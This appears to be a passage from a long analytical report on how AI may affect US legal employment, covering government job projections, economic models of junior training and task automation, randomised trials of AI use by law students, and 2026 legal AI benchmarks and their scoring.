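US government projections are closer to this view than to Susskind's. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026), published in August, forecasts that total US jobs will grow 3.5% between 2025 and 2035, and the bureau expects legal occupations as a group to grow about as fast. The 2024–34 edition includes projections for lawyers and paralegals, and O*NET OnLine gives the bureau's projection for legal secretaries over the same period.

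| Occupation | Jobs in 2024 | Projected jobs in 2034 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 864,800 | 900,700 | up 4% |
| Paralegals and legal assistants | 376,200 | 376,800 | almost none |
| Legal secretaries | 156,300 | 147,300 | down 6% |

The bureau also projects 39,300 job openings a year for paralegals, but nearly all of them are to replace people who retire or change occupation. It projects a net gain of 600 jobs over ten years.

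The Bureau of Labor Statistics explains in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* that its economists extend past relationships in the data and assume that technology will advance about as fast as it has before. They then adjust for particular technologies, conservatively and only where they find convincing evidence. In the 2024–34 edition, they reduced paralegals' projected share of employment because AI is automating research and document preparation. The bureau lists no such adjustment for lawyers, although it warns in its profile of the occupation that automation or cheaper providers may take some routine work.

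The 4% growth projected for lawyers is roughly what would happen if AI turned out to be another ordinary office technology. That assumption may be right, but people who expect near-total automation reject it, so the projection isn't evidence against them. For the 2025–35 edition, the bureau lists legal services among the areas where it concentrated its AI-related changes and acknowledges that technology may now advance faster than in the past.

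The Bureau of Labor Statistics has also begun to sort occupations into four levels of AI exposure, from low to very high. These labels don't fill the gap because, according to the bureau's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, the theoretical scores behind them assume AI no more capable than that of mid-2023.

### Legal work that AI creates

AI also creates work for lawyers that is unrelated to cheaper contracts. A company building a data centre needs land, permits, electricity and large loans, and lawyers draft and negotiate the agreements. LawFuel's *US Law Firm Revenue Jumps 12.4% in First Half of 2026* (2026) reports figures from the bank Wells Fargo for more than 140 firms, including 69 of the Am Law 100. Lawyers' hours rose 4.8% from a year earlier, and LawFuel links a "meaningful part" of the work to investment in AI, without giving a figure.

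Other things increased demand too. Brown reports that Thomson Reuters attributed the surge in 2025 to trade wars, regulatory upheaval and geopolitical tension. The record level of legal employment may therefore not be due to the Jevons effect. Data-centre deals, for example, would need lawyers even if no lawyer had ever used a chatbot, and those deals could fall off quickly if investors lost interest.

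Demand from disputes and regulation may last longer. An employer that uses AI to screen job applicants needs advice on discrimination law, and the applicants it rejects may sue. Chang also suggests, more speculatively, that lawmakers hold back from some rules because compliance is expensive, and may write more of them if AI makes compliance cheap. Each new rule needs interpreting, enforcing and sometimes litigating. Chang's precedent is US air pollution law, which became stricter and more complicated as pollution controls improved.

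If lawmakers add rules because software can handle them cheaply, the number of rules could double and lawyers could still spend less time on compliance. Enforcement and lawsuits look like a safer source of work because they involve an opponent and often a judge.

Inside law firms, AI creates tasks such as writing prompts, checking output and overseeing how colleagues use the tools. Chang cites a 2019 article in which the economists Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that new tasks added about 0.47% a year to US labour demand between 1947 and 1987. But they found that over the next three decades, automation displaced workers faster and new tasks appeared more slowly.

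### If the models do the checking too

But most of these new tasks also consist of reading and writing text, so AI could do them too. A second model could look up every case cited in a memo, compare the quotations with the originals and send a lawyer only the doubtful ones. Prompt writing may disappear as a speciality even sooner, since agents already plan many of their own steps. If AI took over these tasks, more cases or more rules would require more computing but little extra work from lawyers.

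Chang replies that the models' limits are probably permanent, because matching patterns is different from understanding. The main support is a December 2025 magazine article, which is weak evidence for a permanent limit because the technology has changed so much since then.

Liability and trust are a better reply, because they would still matter if the software were good at law. A client who loses money through careless advice can sue the lawyer, and the lawyer can lose the licence to practise. A board settling a large claim may want that protection even if it believes the model is right more often than the lawyer. Software companies could offer something similar by insuring their products' advice. Many clients would accept the risk of using the software for a routine confidentiality agreement, but they would probably be slower to accept it for a large claim.

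But a client can hold a lawyer responsible without paying for many hours of the lawyer's time. If a partner needed only one hour to check an AI agent's draft of a research memo that would otherwise take ten hours, the client would still have a lawyer to sue, but the firm would need ten times as many memos to fill the same number of hours.

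## The view that the losses fall on juniors and paralegals

The number of lawyers could hold steady or grow while junior and paralegal jobs disappear. Law firms pay new associates and paralegals largely for first drafts, document review and routine research, the tasks AI does most easily. They pay partners to win clients, decide whether to sue and take the blame for mistakes. People who hold this view can agree with Susskind that software will do most of the document work and with Chang that clients will want more legal advice, but they expect the extra work to go to experienced lawyers.

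In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, Luis Garicano, the economist behind the model of law-firm hierarchies, argues that AI's effect on lawyers depends on whether they are above a "supervision threshold". A lawyer who can spot a bad clause in an AI draft is above it and can use the software to handle more deals. Most new law graduates can't do this yet, so they compete with the software.

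### Four associates or two

In a hypothetical team, a partner bills 1,600 hours a year at $1,000 an hour, and four associates each bill 1,800 hours at $600 and cost the firm $500,000. If AI costs the team $100,000 a year, halves the associate hours that each matter needs and leaves the partner's own hours unchanged, two associates can do the work of four.

| | Four associates | Two associates with AI, hourly billing | Two associates with AI, fixed fees |
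|---|---|---|---|
| Fees from clients | $5.92m | $3.76m | $5.92m |
| Cost of associates | $2.00m | $1.00m | $1.00m |
| Cost of AI | none | $0.10m | $0.10m |
| Left for the partner | $3.92m | $2.66m | $4.82m |

With fixed fees, the partner gains $900,000 a year from the smaller team, and could raise the remaining associates' pay by $100,000 each and still be $700,000 better off. The partner loses $1.26 million with hourly billing at the old rates, and so has a strong incentive to delay the change. If the associates' rate rose to $950 an hour, the partner would break even and clients would still pay about 15% less than before.

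The firm could instead keep all four associates and take on twice as many matters, but the partner would have to bill 3,200 hours. Canadian Lawyer's *AI is making the partner the new bottleneck in law firms* (2026) argues that senior judgement is becoming the constraint as AI absorbs junior work. Growth therefore requires more partners. Three of the old teams have three partners and 12 associates. If the number of matters rises by two-thirds, the firm needs five of the new teams, with five partners and ten associates. The total is still 15 lawyers, but two fewer are associates. Matters would have to double before the firm needed 12 associates again.

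These losses can occur without layoffs. Garicano (2025), in *Discussion of AI in the Knowledge Economy*, cites research showing that junior employment at companies that adopt AI falls mainly because hiring slows, while more of the existing staff are promoted.

The result depends on the partner spending the same number of hours on each matter. If mistakes that associates used to catch now reach the partner, each matter will take more of the partner's time and the smaller team will handle fewer matters.

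### Easy tasks and hard tasks

Pay depends on which tasks software automates. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, rank tasks by how much skill they need and assume a worker must be able to do every task left in the job. If software automates an occupation's easier tasks, fewer people can do the remaining ones, so pay rises and fewer people enter the occupation. If it automates the hardest tasks, less qualified people can do the job, so pay falls and employment grows.

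Their main example compares two kinds of clerk whose routine work computers took over. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving. Inventory clerks lost tasks such as computing prices and were left with counting, weighing and stocking.

| | Jobs in 1980 | Jobs in 2018 | Real hourly pay in 1980 | Real hourly pay in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62m | 1.11m | $13.07 | $18.17 |
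| Inventory clerks | 0.54m | 1.48m | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Autor and Thompson then tested the idea on 303 US occupations, comparing their task lists from 1977 and 2018. They measured the expertise a task requires by how rare and specialised the words in its official description are. A one-standard-deviation increase in an occupation's average expertise went with about 18% higher pay, and an increase of a tenth of a standard deviation went with about 5% lower employment. Separately, a 10% net change in the number of tasks moved employment by about 14% in the same direction.

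Associates look more like the accounting clerks. Sorting documents and looking up settled law are easy for a lawyer, and the work that remains once AI does them is harder, such as deciding whether a bad lease should change the price of a company. On this theory, associates who can do the harder work will earn more, and firms will hire fewer people straight from law school. But the theory treats an occupation as a single job, whereas lawyers start with the easy tasks and spend years working up to the hard ones. Some people who would have become good at the hard tasks by their fifth year may never be hired.

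The temporary lawyers who review documents are in a worse position, because that task is nearly their whole job. Autor and Thompson found four occupations where employment collapsed, including telephone operators. They say these cases contradict their model, which assumes that every occupation keeps some work machines can't do.

The prediction for paralegals depends on which of their tasks AI takes over. Research and drafting probably need the most legal training of their tasks, while scheduling and filing need less. If AI takes over research and drafting, paralegals will resemble the inventory clerks, with lower pay and easier entry. If it takes over sorting and filing and leaves them to interview witnesses and check drafts, they will resemble the accounting clerks.

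Even in the first case, the theory doesn't guarantee more paralegal jobs, because the occupation would also have fewer tasks. Autor and Thompson's estimates imply that losing a tenth of its tasks would cut employment by about 14%. To offset that, the average expertise of the remaining tasks would have to fall by nearly 0.3 standard deviations, which would lower pay by about 5%. These estimates are averages over four decades of older technology, so they show the trade-off only roughly.

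Like the Jevons argument, the model depends on an elasticity of demand above 1. Autor and Thompson admit that accounting clerks may have lost jobs simply because employers already had all the bookkeeping they wanted. Paralegals could easily have the same problem, since cheaper filing doesn't by itself create more lawsuits.

### Who trains the next partners

Nik Guggenberger, a law professor at the University of Houston, told Axios that junior work has always served for both billing and training (*AI threatens Big Law's talent pipeline*, 2026). A first-year associate who reads thousands of contracts brings in fees and, in theory, learns what a normal contract looks like.

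The fees also made law firms willing to train associates who might leave. Gary Becker pointed out that companies hesitate to teach skills that are useful elsewhere, because a rival can hire the worker afterwards, but associates earned money for their firms while they learned. Suppose AI removes the billable work and a new associate loses the firm $200,000 a year for two years. A rival that waits until the third year can offer a $100,000 bonus and still spend $300,000 less than the firm that did the training.

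Anthea Roberts and David Wilkins, who write for Harvard Law School's Center on the Legal Profession, argue in *The training crisis* (2026) that this could leave the whole profession short of experienced lawyers. They think each firm acts sensibly when it automates junior work, but that together the firms destroy their own supply of trained lawyers. Firms need experienced lawyers but don't much care who trained them. In-house departments have long hired lawyers whom firms trained, and The Global Legal Post reports in *Demand for AI experience drives lateral associate hiring increase, study finds* that mid-size firms now lean towards experienced associates over graduates, mainly because the associates need less training. Roberts and Wilkins add that as AI improves, its mistakes become harder to spot, so checking its work takes more judgement, which fewer people are acquiring.

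Large firms need juniors to succeed their partners, but that need protects only a small part of their graduate hiring. If associates stay for six years and a partner's career lasts 25, about 17 people pass through a team of four associates in that time, and about eight through a team of two. Either is plenty to replace one partner. Halving the team would mean about nine fewer lawyers leaving for companies, government or smaller firms, so those employers would probably feel the shortage first.

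Garicano and Rayo, in *Training in the Age of AI*, model when training a junior is still worthwhile for a senior. The junior has no money and can't credibly promise to pay later, so the junior covers the training by working for less than the work is worth. According to Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), AI has two opposite effects on this bargain. It raises the skill a junior needs to be useful, because one who can only do what the software does has nothing to offer. It also increases how much a well-trained associate can produce. Training is sure to stay worthwhile if the trained associate with AI produces more than *e* (about 2.718) times what AI produces alone.

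A stripped-down calculation shows where that number comes from. The partner teaches gradually, since an associate who had learned everything would leave. To make staying worthwhile, the associate's skill has to grow at the rate *r* at which both of them discount the future. If full training takes *T* years and a trained associate produces *X* a year, the associate must start at *X* × e^(−*rT*), and the present value of the associate's work to the partner is

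*X* × e^(−*rT*) × *T*

A longer training period gives the partner more years of cheap work, but the associate starts at a lower level. The best length is *T* = 1/*r*, which has the associate start at *X*/e, or about 37% of full output. AI doesn't affect this arrangement unless it can produce more than that on its own, in which case the partner has less left to teach in exchange for cheap work.

Suppose a trained associate using AI produces work worth $1 million a year. The bargain would hold if AI alone could produce $300,000 of that, but would be at risk if it could produce $600,000. The bargain might survive while AI remains below the threshold, but Garicano and Rayo warn that further advances could make whole careers unviable.

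Training can get worse even if firms hire as many graduates as before. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide 2025) models juniors who learn by working next to experts and become about as good as those experts. If the best firms automate and take 50 graduates instead of 100, the other 50 may find jobs at weaker firms. Output rises at first, but fewer juniors learn from the best lawyers, and those who train at weaker firms have less to teach the next generation. Ide gets the opposite result if AI lets the best experts supervise enough extra work to take on more juniors in total. He thinks the early evidence fits the pessimistic case better, though there is little direct evidence on where displaced juniors end up.

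### The case that juniors gain

The old apprenticeship may not be much of a loss. Roberts and Wilkins concede that nobody has shown that reading documents at three in the morning is an effective way to learn law. According to an article from Bloomberg Government, associates competed for a busy partner's attention, and the steady flow of drafting hid how little they were taught. Juniors also won't disappear when AI takes over the drafting, according to the article, because AI can't take responsibility for the result.

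On this account, AI lets juniors start on harder work sooner. A second-year associate could use it to prepare the first draft of a purchase agreement, then spend the time saved on the negotiation. A Thomson Reuters article describes this as training with "the boring parts stripped out", although it warns that some firms will remove the old work and put nothing in its place. A paralegal using AI might take over first drafts that used to go to an associate. In Autor and Thompson's framework, that adds expert tasks to the paralegal's job, which should raise pay. MIT Sloan's summary of their research says employers have some choice between building more specialised jobs and opening existing ones to less experienced people.

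A randomised trial at the University of Minnesota gives this side some support. About 100 second- and third-year law students summarised the law from a packet of materials, answered questions about it from memory, applied it to a set of facts and revised the result. One group could use AI for the first and last tasks, the other only for the last. The students who had used AI at the start did better later, even when working without it, according to the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*. Daniel Schwarcz, one of the researchers, told Law360 (*In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*) that AI had helped the students understand the legal framework. However, AI improved weak drafts but made first-rate ones worse, according to TaxProf Blog.

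Other trials have had different results. In Bloomberg Law's *University of Texas Law Alters AI Policy to Stop Skills Loss* (2026), Julian Nyarko of Stanford cites a Cornell study in which students who used AI on one task did worse on later ones and gave up sooner. Neither result is much evidence of what happens over five years of practice. The Minnesota students also had a packet of materials and a reason to learn it, while an associate with a deadline may just send the draft on.

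Whether juniors lose out may depend most on how much help the software needs. In Garicano's analysis, AI that can work alone replaces less experienced workers and makes top experts more valuable, while AI that needs a person to guide it helps novices most. The chatbots of 2023 were closer to the kind that needs guidance, and legal agents are closer to the kind that works alone, so evidence that juniors gained from chatbots may not apply to agents.

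### What each side predicts

Large law firms' plans suggest they expect fewer beginners. Mealey's *Law Firms' Junior Roles At Risk From AI, Report Says* cites a December 2025 report in which 86% of them planned to employ more associates through 2027, but only 35% planned larger first-year classes. Bloomberg Government's *Law Firms Eye Mergers Amid Modest Demand, Citi Finds* adds that 63% expected AI to affect their ratio of associates to partners, up from 43% a year earlier. Brad Hildebrandt, who co-wrote the report, did not expect AI to cause associate layoffs.

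| Measure | If the losses fall on juniors and paralegals | If AI helps them do harder work |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate hiring | Falls, or lags well behind hiring of experienced lawyers | Keeps pace with hiring of experienced lawyers |
| Associate pay | Rises for the few whom firms still hire | Rises along with hiring |
| Paralegal vacancies | Fall faster than vacancies for lawyers | Hold up, and ask for more advanced skills |
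| Paralegal pay | Falls or stagnates | Rises |

Associate pay alone can't show which side is right, because both expect it to rise. For paralegals, pay and employment are more informative together. If both fall, employers want fewer paralegals. If they move in opposite directions, that fits Autor and Thompson's theory, in which rising pay suggests that AI took over the easy tasks and falling pay suggests that it took over the hard ones.

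The 200 largest US firms hired almost as many new graduates in 2025 as in 2022, according to Artificial Lawyer's *New Associate Hiring is Flat* (2026). New graduates could still be a shrinking share of hires at growing firms, so graduate hiring also needs to be compared with hiring of experienced lawyers.

Vacancies are a poor guide to the number of jobs, because employers advertise mostly to replace people who leave. The Global Recruiter's *AI Reduces Entry-Level Legal Hiring* (2026) reports that British paralegal vacancies have fallen by more than 60% since 2023. But if fewer paralegals quit, vacancies can drop sharply while the number of jobs stays the same.

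## How well AI tools do legal work

Each of the three views depends on the software being good at something different. Susskind's forecast requires tools that lawyers can leave unsupervised, but a first-year associate could lose work to a tool that only gives the partner a decent draft to correct. Researchers test the tools in controlled experiments, which compare the speed and quality of people's legal work with and without AI, and in benchmarks, which score the AI working alone.

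### Law students with and without AI

In the summer of 2023, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz ran the first randomised trial of a language model as a lawyer's assistant (*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). Sixty law students at the University of Minnesota did four tasks typical of a junior lawyer, some with GPT-4 and some without. The students had several hours of training first, and the graders didn't know who had used AI.

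| Task | Change in time with GPT-4 | Change in grade (4-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint that starts a lawsuit | −24.1% | +0.17 |
| Contract | −32.1% | +0.24 |
| Section of an employee handbook | −21.1% | +0.07 |
| Memo to a client | −11.8% | −0.07 |

GPT-4 saved time on every task but improved quality only slightly. Where quality improved, the weakest students gained the most. Fast and slow students saved about the same amount of time. Choi and colleagues considered these results a lower bound on the benefits, because lawyers would get more practice, specialised tools and better models.

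They were right about quality, at least for litigation work. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) tested two tools from 2024, o1-preview and Vincent AI. o1-preview is an OpenAI model that works through a problem before it answers, while Vincent AI searches legal sources and bases its answers on them. According to Law Quadrangle (2025), the 127 participants were students at Minnesota and Michigan. Each did two tasks without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent.

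LawSites' *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) reports the working paper's detailed results. On five of the six tasks, o1-preview cut the time by 12% to 28% and Vincent by 14% to 37%. Quality rose by 10% to 28% on four tasks with o1-preview, and by 8% to 15% with Vincent. Neither tool improved the one transactional task, a confidentiality agreement.

The time savings are about the same as GPT-4's a year earlier, so most of the progress was in quality. Clients may value better briefs, but a firm needs just as many associates if the briefs take as long to write.

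Schwarcz and colleagues also report productivity gains of 50% to 130% on five tasks. Productivity here means output for the time spent, whereas in law-firm reports it means billable hours per lawyer. Even a 37% cut in time would let someone finish only about 59% more tasks an hour, so the larger gains must include credit for better work. The time saving is the more useful number for staffing. Two law firms and the two law schools paid for the trial, and OpenAI and Vincent's maker, vLex, provided free access.

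The 2026 Minnesota trial tested whether AI harms students' learning and also measured how well they worked while using it. Law360 reports that AI improved overall performance by nearly 60%. According to the blog Midwest Frontier AI, the students used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and even the comparison group had it for the final edit. The improvement is larger than any quality gain in the previous trial, but the tasks were different, so it's hard to say how much of the difference came from the newer model.

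*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes another trial, in which researchers worked with the Superior Court of Los Angeles County to test a tool for the court. Companies that buy unpaid debts sue the debtors there, and the debtors usually don't respond. Before a judge rules for the company by default, court attorneys check more than a dozen requirements, such as whether the debt is too old to sue over. A case file averages about 55 pages, and the attorneys have about four minutes for each one.

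The researchers built an assistant that checks each requirement on a fixed checklist and highlights the passages it relied on. In a test with 66 law students, those who used it were on average 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster per requirement. The gains were largest when students had to search many documents, where they made up to 62% fewer errors and took up to 34% less time. The researchers were testing their own tool, and the task was a fixed checklist, so the results may not carry over to drafting or open-ended research.

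How an AI tool presents its answer seems to matter a lot. Worledge and colleagues cite an experiment by Nielsen and colleagues in which 206 law students worked with legal complaints. AI highlighting cut their time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality, possibly because readers can check a highlighted sentence in context but have to go back to the complaint to check a summary.

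### The missing trial with practising lawyers

All these participants were students, as were the 164 people who took an issue-spotting exam for Chen and Bao's *Training for Technology* (2026). Worledge and colleagues cite only one experiment with practising lawyers, by Tan and colleagues (2025), and it had four participants. The lawyers saved a lot of time checking whether datasets complied with their licences, but the researchers did not measure any change in accuracy.

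Experienced lawyers might save less time than students. A member of Schwarcz's team concedes in Insurance Thought Leadership's *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work* that, in many contexts, correcting AI-assisted work has taken longer than writing it directly or has produced worse results, especially for highly skilled lawyers. The writer thinks the evidence increasingly favours AI, but relies on the trial with 127 students. A partner who has negotiated 200 purchase agreements may already know which clause to use, and so gain little from a draft that needs reading line by line.

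The trials also measure single tasks that suit the software. If an associate spends half the week on document work and AI saves 25% of that time, it saves 12.5% of the week. That would still be more than three times the 3.5% of hours that legal workers report saving.

### From short questions to whole assignments

Legal benchmarks have become much harder since 2023. LegalBench, an early one, consists mostly of short questions with known answers, such as whether a piece of evidence counts as hearsay. In *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026) collected published scores from six legal benchmarks. They found that the best LegalBench score rose from about 64% in early 2023 to 89% in October 2026.

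All three researchers work for micro1, the company that made three of those benchmarks, and Yang led that work. They disclose this and say the independent benchmarks alone support their conclusion that AI does many individual legal tasks well but doesn't yet complete complex work reliably.

Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026) tests work that is closer to an associate's job. In one sample question, a Virginia trucking company leases two refrigerated trailers from a finance company, the compressors fail, and the manufacturer goes bankrupt. The AI has to work out whether the trucking company can stop paying, which depends on special rules for finance leases. It can search case law and the web for up to three hours before answering.

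Practising lawyers wrote the questions and listed the points that a correct answer to each must contain, about nine per question on average. The criterion score is the share of these points a model gets right. The all-pass score, which Vals AI treats as the main result, is the share of questions on which a model gets every point right. The best all-pass score rose from 48% in July 2026 to 55% in October, and stood at 55.8% on 5 November. With 208 test questions, the margin of error is about seven percentage points either way. The five leading models are within one percentage point of each other, so they are effectively tied.

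Models do worst when they have to reconcile conflicting authorities, for example when courts disagree. Across all models, the all-pass score was 20.7% on those questions and 28.4% overall. The score was 49% in health law and 16% in family law, where people often can't afford a lawyer. The family-law figure comes from 22 questions.

Harvey, the company whose platform Allen & Overy adopted in 2023, published a harder test, the Legal Agent Benchmark, in May 2026. An AI agent receives a folder of documents and must produce finished legal work. In one task, which is standard work for associates, the agent reviews an acquisition target's contracts for clauses that a change of ownership would trigger and writes a report for the deal team. The benchmark has over 1,200 tasks in 24 practice areas and 75,000 grading criteria, or about 60 per task (Baruo, 2026).

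| Benchmark | What the AI does | Type of score | Best published score in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench | Answers short legal-reasoning questions | Accuracy | 89% (October) |
| Legal Research Bench | Researches a question of US law and writes an answer | All-pass | 48% (July), 55% (October), 56% (November) |
| Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark | Produces finished legal work from a folder of documents | All-pass | 7% (May), 25% (October), 27% (November) |
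| ContractBench | Reviews and marks up contracts | Weighted criteria | 58% (October) |
| RedlineBench | Negotiates a software contract over several rounds | Weighted criteria | 50% (June) |
| LegalReasonBench | Works through long legal matters in stages | Weighted criteria | 51% (October) |

The last three benchmarks come from micro1. ContractBench, made with the company Ivo, has 350 tasks on five types of agreement and grades the AI's edits against those of five attorneys. The best score was 69% on commercial leases and 57% on intellectual property licences. RedlineBench, made with the company Crosby, covers contracts for online software. LegalReasonBench splits 50 matters into 122 assignments, and no model met every criterion on any matter.

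Models score only 50% to 58% on these three benchmarks, even with partial credit, while the leading models meet about 95% of Harvey's criteria. The tasks and weighting differ, so the gap doesn't show that either company is wrong. But micro1's scores make AI look much weaker, and relying on them alone would be unwise. Harvey also has an interest in the results, because it sells software built on other companies' models and benefits if those models look incomplete without it.

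### Models released in November 2026

Vals AI ran Harvey's benchmark on 44 models, using 120 tasks that Harvey keeps private (*HLAB-Vals-1.1*, 2026). As of 19 November, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the highest all-pass score, at 27.1%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 16.3% and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol 12.1%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released ten days earlier, was one of the strongest models on general benchmarks but scored only 5.0%.

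Vals AI doesn't explain the low score. Fable 5.2 seems unlikely to be that much worse at law, since its predecessor, Fable 5.1, shared a five-way tie for first on Legal Research Bench. With all-pass grading, a single recurring mistake, perhaps in how the model saves or formats its documents, could make it fail nearly every task. This is a guess, but it is a reason not to treat the ranking as a measure of legal ability.

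The rise from 7% in May to 27% in November is also partly due to changes in the test. The May figure comes from Harvey's first release and the later ones from Vals AI, which warns that its November scores are not comparable with its earlier ones. For the new version, Harvey removed 17 criteria that no model could have met, which had made as many as 14% of the 120 tasks impossible to pass. Vals AI also no longer fails models for running out of room for text, and it now reminds models to submit their work if they stop before doing so.

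Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) reported in July on a separate run with a different set-up. Claude Fable 5 led with 14.2%, and 13 of the 28 models passed no tasks. This run left out Harvey's document tools and used one AI judge instead of Harvey's two. It also required the exact filename, so a good report with the wrong name didn't count.

Models have clearly improved since May, though by how much is uncertain. They are also cheap. Gemini 4 Argon took about 29 minutes per task and cost $10.55, roughly what a client pays for one minute of an associate's time at $600 an hour.

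### Why a model can meet 96% of the criteria and fail most tasks

Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3% of the individual criteria in the November run but failed nearly three-quarters of the tasks, because missing a single criterion fails the whole task. Each task has about 60 criteria, so the model missed an average of about two per task.

If a model meets each criterion with probability *p*, and a task has *n* criteria that it meets or misses independently, the chance of passing the task is

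*p*^*n*

In a run that Zhang and colleagues cite, the best model without extra legal software met about 83% of Harvey's criteria. If a model met each criterion independently at that rate, it would meet all of 20 criteria about 2% of the time, and all of 60 about once in 70,000 tasks. Small improvements near 100% have a large effect on the all-pass score, the share of tasks on which a model meets every criterion. With 60 criteria, going from 96.3% to 99% would raise the all-pass score from about 10% to 55%, and a 90% all-pass score would require meeting about 99.8% of the criteria.

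Independence is an assumption, and the real scores show that it's wrong.

| Model and run | Criterion score | All-pass score if 60 criteria were independent | Actual all-pass score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Artificial Analysis, July | 93.6% | 2% | 14.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Vals AI, November | 94.6% | 4% | 16.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, Vals AI, November | 96.3% | 10% | 27.1% |

Errors tend to cluster within tasks. A model that misreads the date of a lease may also get the notice period, the deadline and the damages wrong, so fewer tasks contain errors than if the errors were spread evenly. Tasks also vary in difficulty and length, and a task with 20 criteria is much easier to pass than one with 100.

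Because of this arithmetic, the same progress can look much larger on one score than on the other. If a model goes from meeting 94.6% of criteria to meeting 96.3%, that is a gain of only 1.7 percentage points, but its all-pass score could rise by two-thirds.

### Invented cases and missing points

The best-known fault of language models in legal work is inventing cases, and courts have sanctioned lawyers for citing them. Companies that sell legal research tools said they had solved the problem by making the AI search real sources first. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested that claim on the 2024 versions of Lexis+ AI, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, and found that each tool hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. These figures include any answer that got the law wrong or cited a source that didn't support it, so the share of answers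 with a completely made-up case was lower.

Those figures still circulate, but they describe products more than two years old. In the trial with 127 students, LawSites reports 11 hallucinations in the work done with o1-preview and three in the work done with Vincent. If every student finished, there were about 254 pieces of work for each tool, so the rates are roughly four and one per hundred. These rates are not directly comparable with the 17% to 33%, which measured the tools' own answers, because students may have caught other errors before handing in their work.

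Some organisations have tried these tools and rejected them. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) describes a project with New Jersey's public defenders, who represent people who are accused of crimes and can't afford a lawyer. The researchers tried using Google's NotebookLM to answer legal questions and also tried searching federal and state case law. Neither was accurate or easy enough to verify, so they settled on a search of the office's own past briefs, which defenders know were written by lawyers but still have to read.

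The 2026 benchmarks don't publish a hallucination rate that could update the older one. Legal Research Bench includes sources in its grading, but an answer can also fail because it omits an exception or a relevant statute, so the best model's 44% failure rate doesn't measure how often it hallucinates. Vals AI finds that models often get most of the required points and miss one or two, which suggests that omissions are now a large part of the problem.

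### Lawyers on the same tests

The leaderboards for Harvey's benchmark and Legal Research Bench list only AI models, so nobody knows whether an associate would beat the 27% all-pass score. Legal Research Bench used human experts to check its AI judge, whose decisions matched the majority of three reviewers 87.4% of the time. Individual reviewers matched the majority 83.4% of the time. The AI judge is therefore at least as consistent as a person, but experts often disagree about whether an answer is right, and a single harsh decision can fail an otherwise good answer.

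Vals AI's earlier reports did include lawyers. For the first, in February 2025, law firms supplied documents and questions with model answers, and a control group of independent lawyers did the same tasks as the software. LegalTechTalk describes the grading as blind. Harvey entered its product in six of the seven tasks. According to Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers*, it beat the lawyers on four and tied with them on one, writing a chronology. Vendors could choose which tasks to enter, which probably made the software look better than it was.

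The second report, in October 2025, covered legal research. Legal Tech Monitor's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that ChatGPT and three specialised products were all more accurate than the lawyers and scored within four points of each other. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that the test had 200 questions and that none of the market leaders took part. Their absence matters to a firm choosing a product, but less for the comparison with lawyers, since even a general chatbot did better than they did.

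*Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (Hemrajani, 2025) is a smaller comparison, in which 50 law students rated the work of five models and a lawyer with a year's experience on a dispute over an insect in a hotel guest's juice. The students didn't know that one of the six was human. They rated the lawyer's case summary below those of all the models, although the lawyer had six hours for each task. Asked which summaries a person had written, 61% picked Claude 3's and only 27% picked the lawyer's. The models, which Hemrajani chose from an April 2024 leaderboard, did much worse on legal research and often made things up. Because the study included only one lawyer, the result is better evidence about the models' fluent writing than about lawyers.

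Worledge and colleagues' audit of 188 debt cases in a Los Angeles court provides some evidence of how often people make mistakes in real legal work. The court had granted a default judgment in every case. In 4% of them, defects should have prevented the judgment. In 10%, the award should have been smaller, and in 32%, the company suing should have had to correct errors first. Depending on how much these groups overlap, the court missed at least one problem in 32% to 46% of cases, which amounts to an all-pass score of 54% to 68% on a checklist of seven requirements.

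The checklist is much shorter than Harvey's list of 60 criteria, and reviewers with four minutes per case can't be expected to catch everything. The law students who compiled the correct answers took about 14 minutes per case and still sometimes disagreed, so the researchers used the majority answer of three. Lawyers in large firms usually have more time, but they would probably fail many tasks too if they had to get all 60 points right.

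### When a lawyer checks the draft

Vals AI defends all-pass grading by arguing that a partly correct legal answer can be more dangerous than a wrong one, because it reads well but leaves out something critical. Artificial Analysis concluded in July that the best model left about 86% of professional legal work "incomplete".

Partners don't expect a perfect first draft from an associate. If a lawyer is going to check the work anyway, an AI draft that meets 58 of 60 criteria might save most of the time the work would take. Schwarcz's colleague argues in Insurance Thought Leadership that the useful comparison is between lawyers with AI and lawyers without it. Harvey's benchmark can't make that comparison, because no lawyer revises the draft before the judges grade it.

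The time a lawyer saves with an AI tool depends on the kind of mistake the tool makes. Suppose an associate needs 15 minutes to read each of 100 contracts for clauses that a change of ownership would trigger, or 25 hours in all. An AI agent reads them in half an hour and flags 20. The associate can check those 20 in five hours, which catches any that were flagged wrongly and still saves 20 hours. But to find a clause the agent missed in the other 80, the associate would have to read those too, which would take the 20 hours saved.

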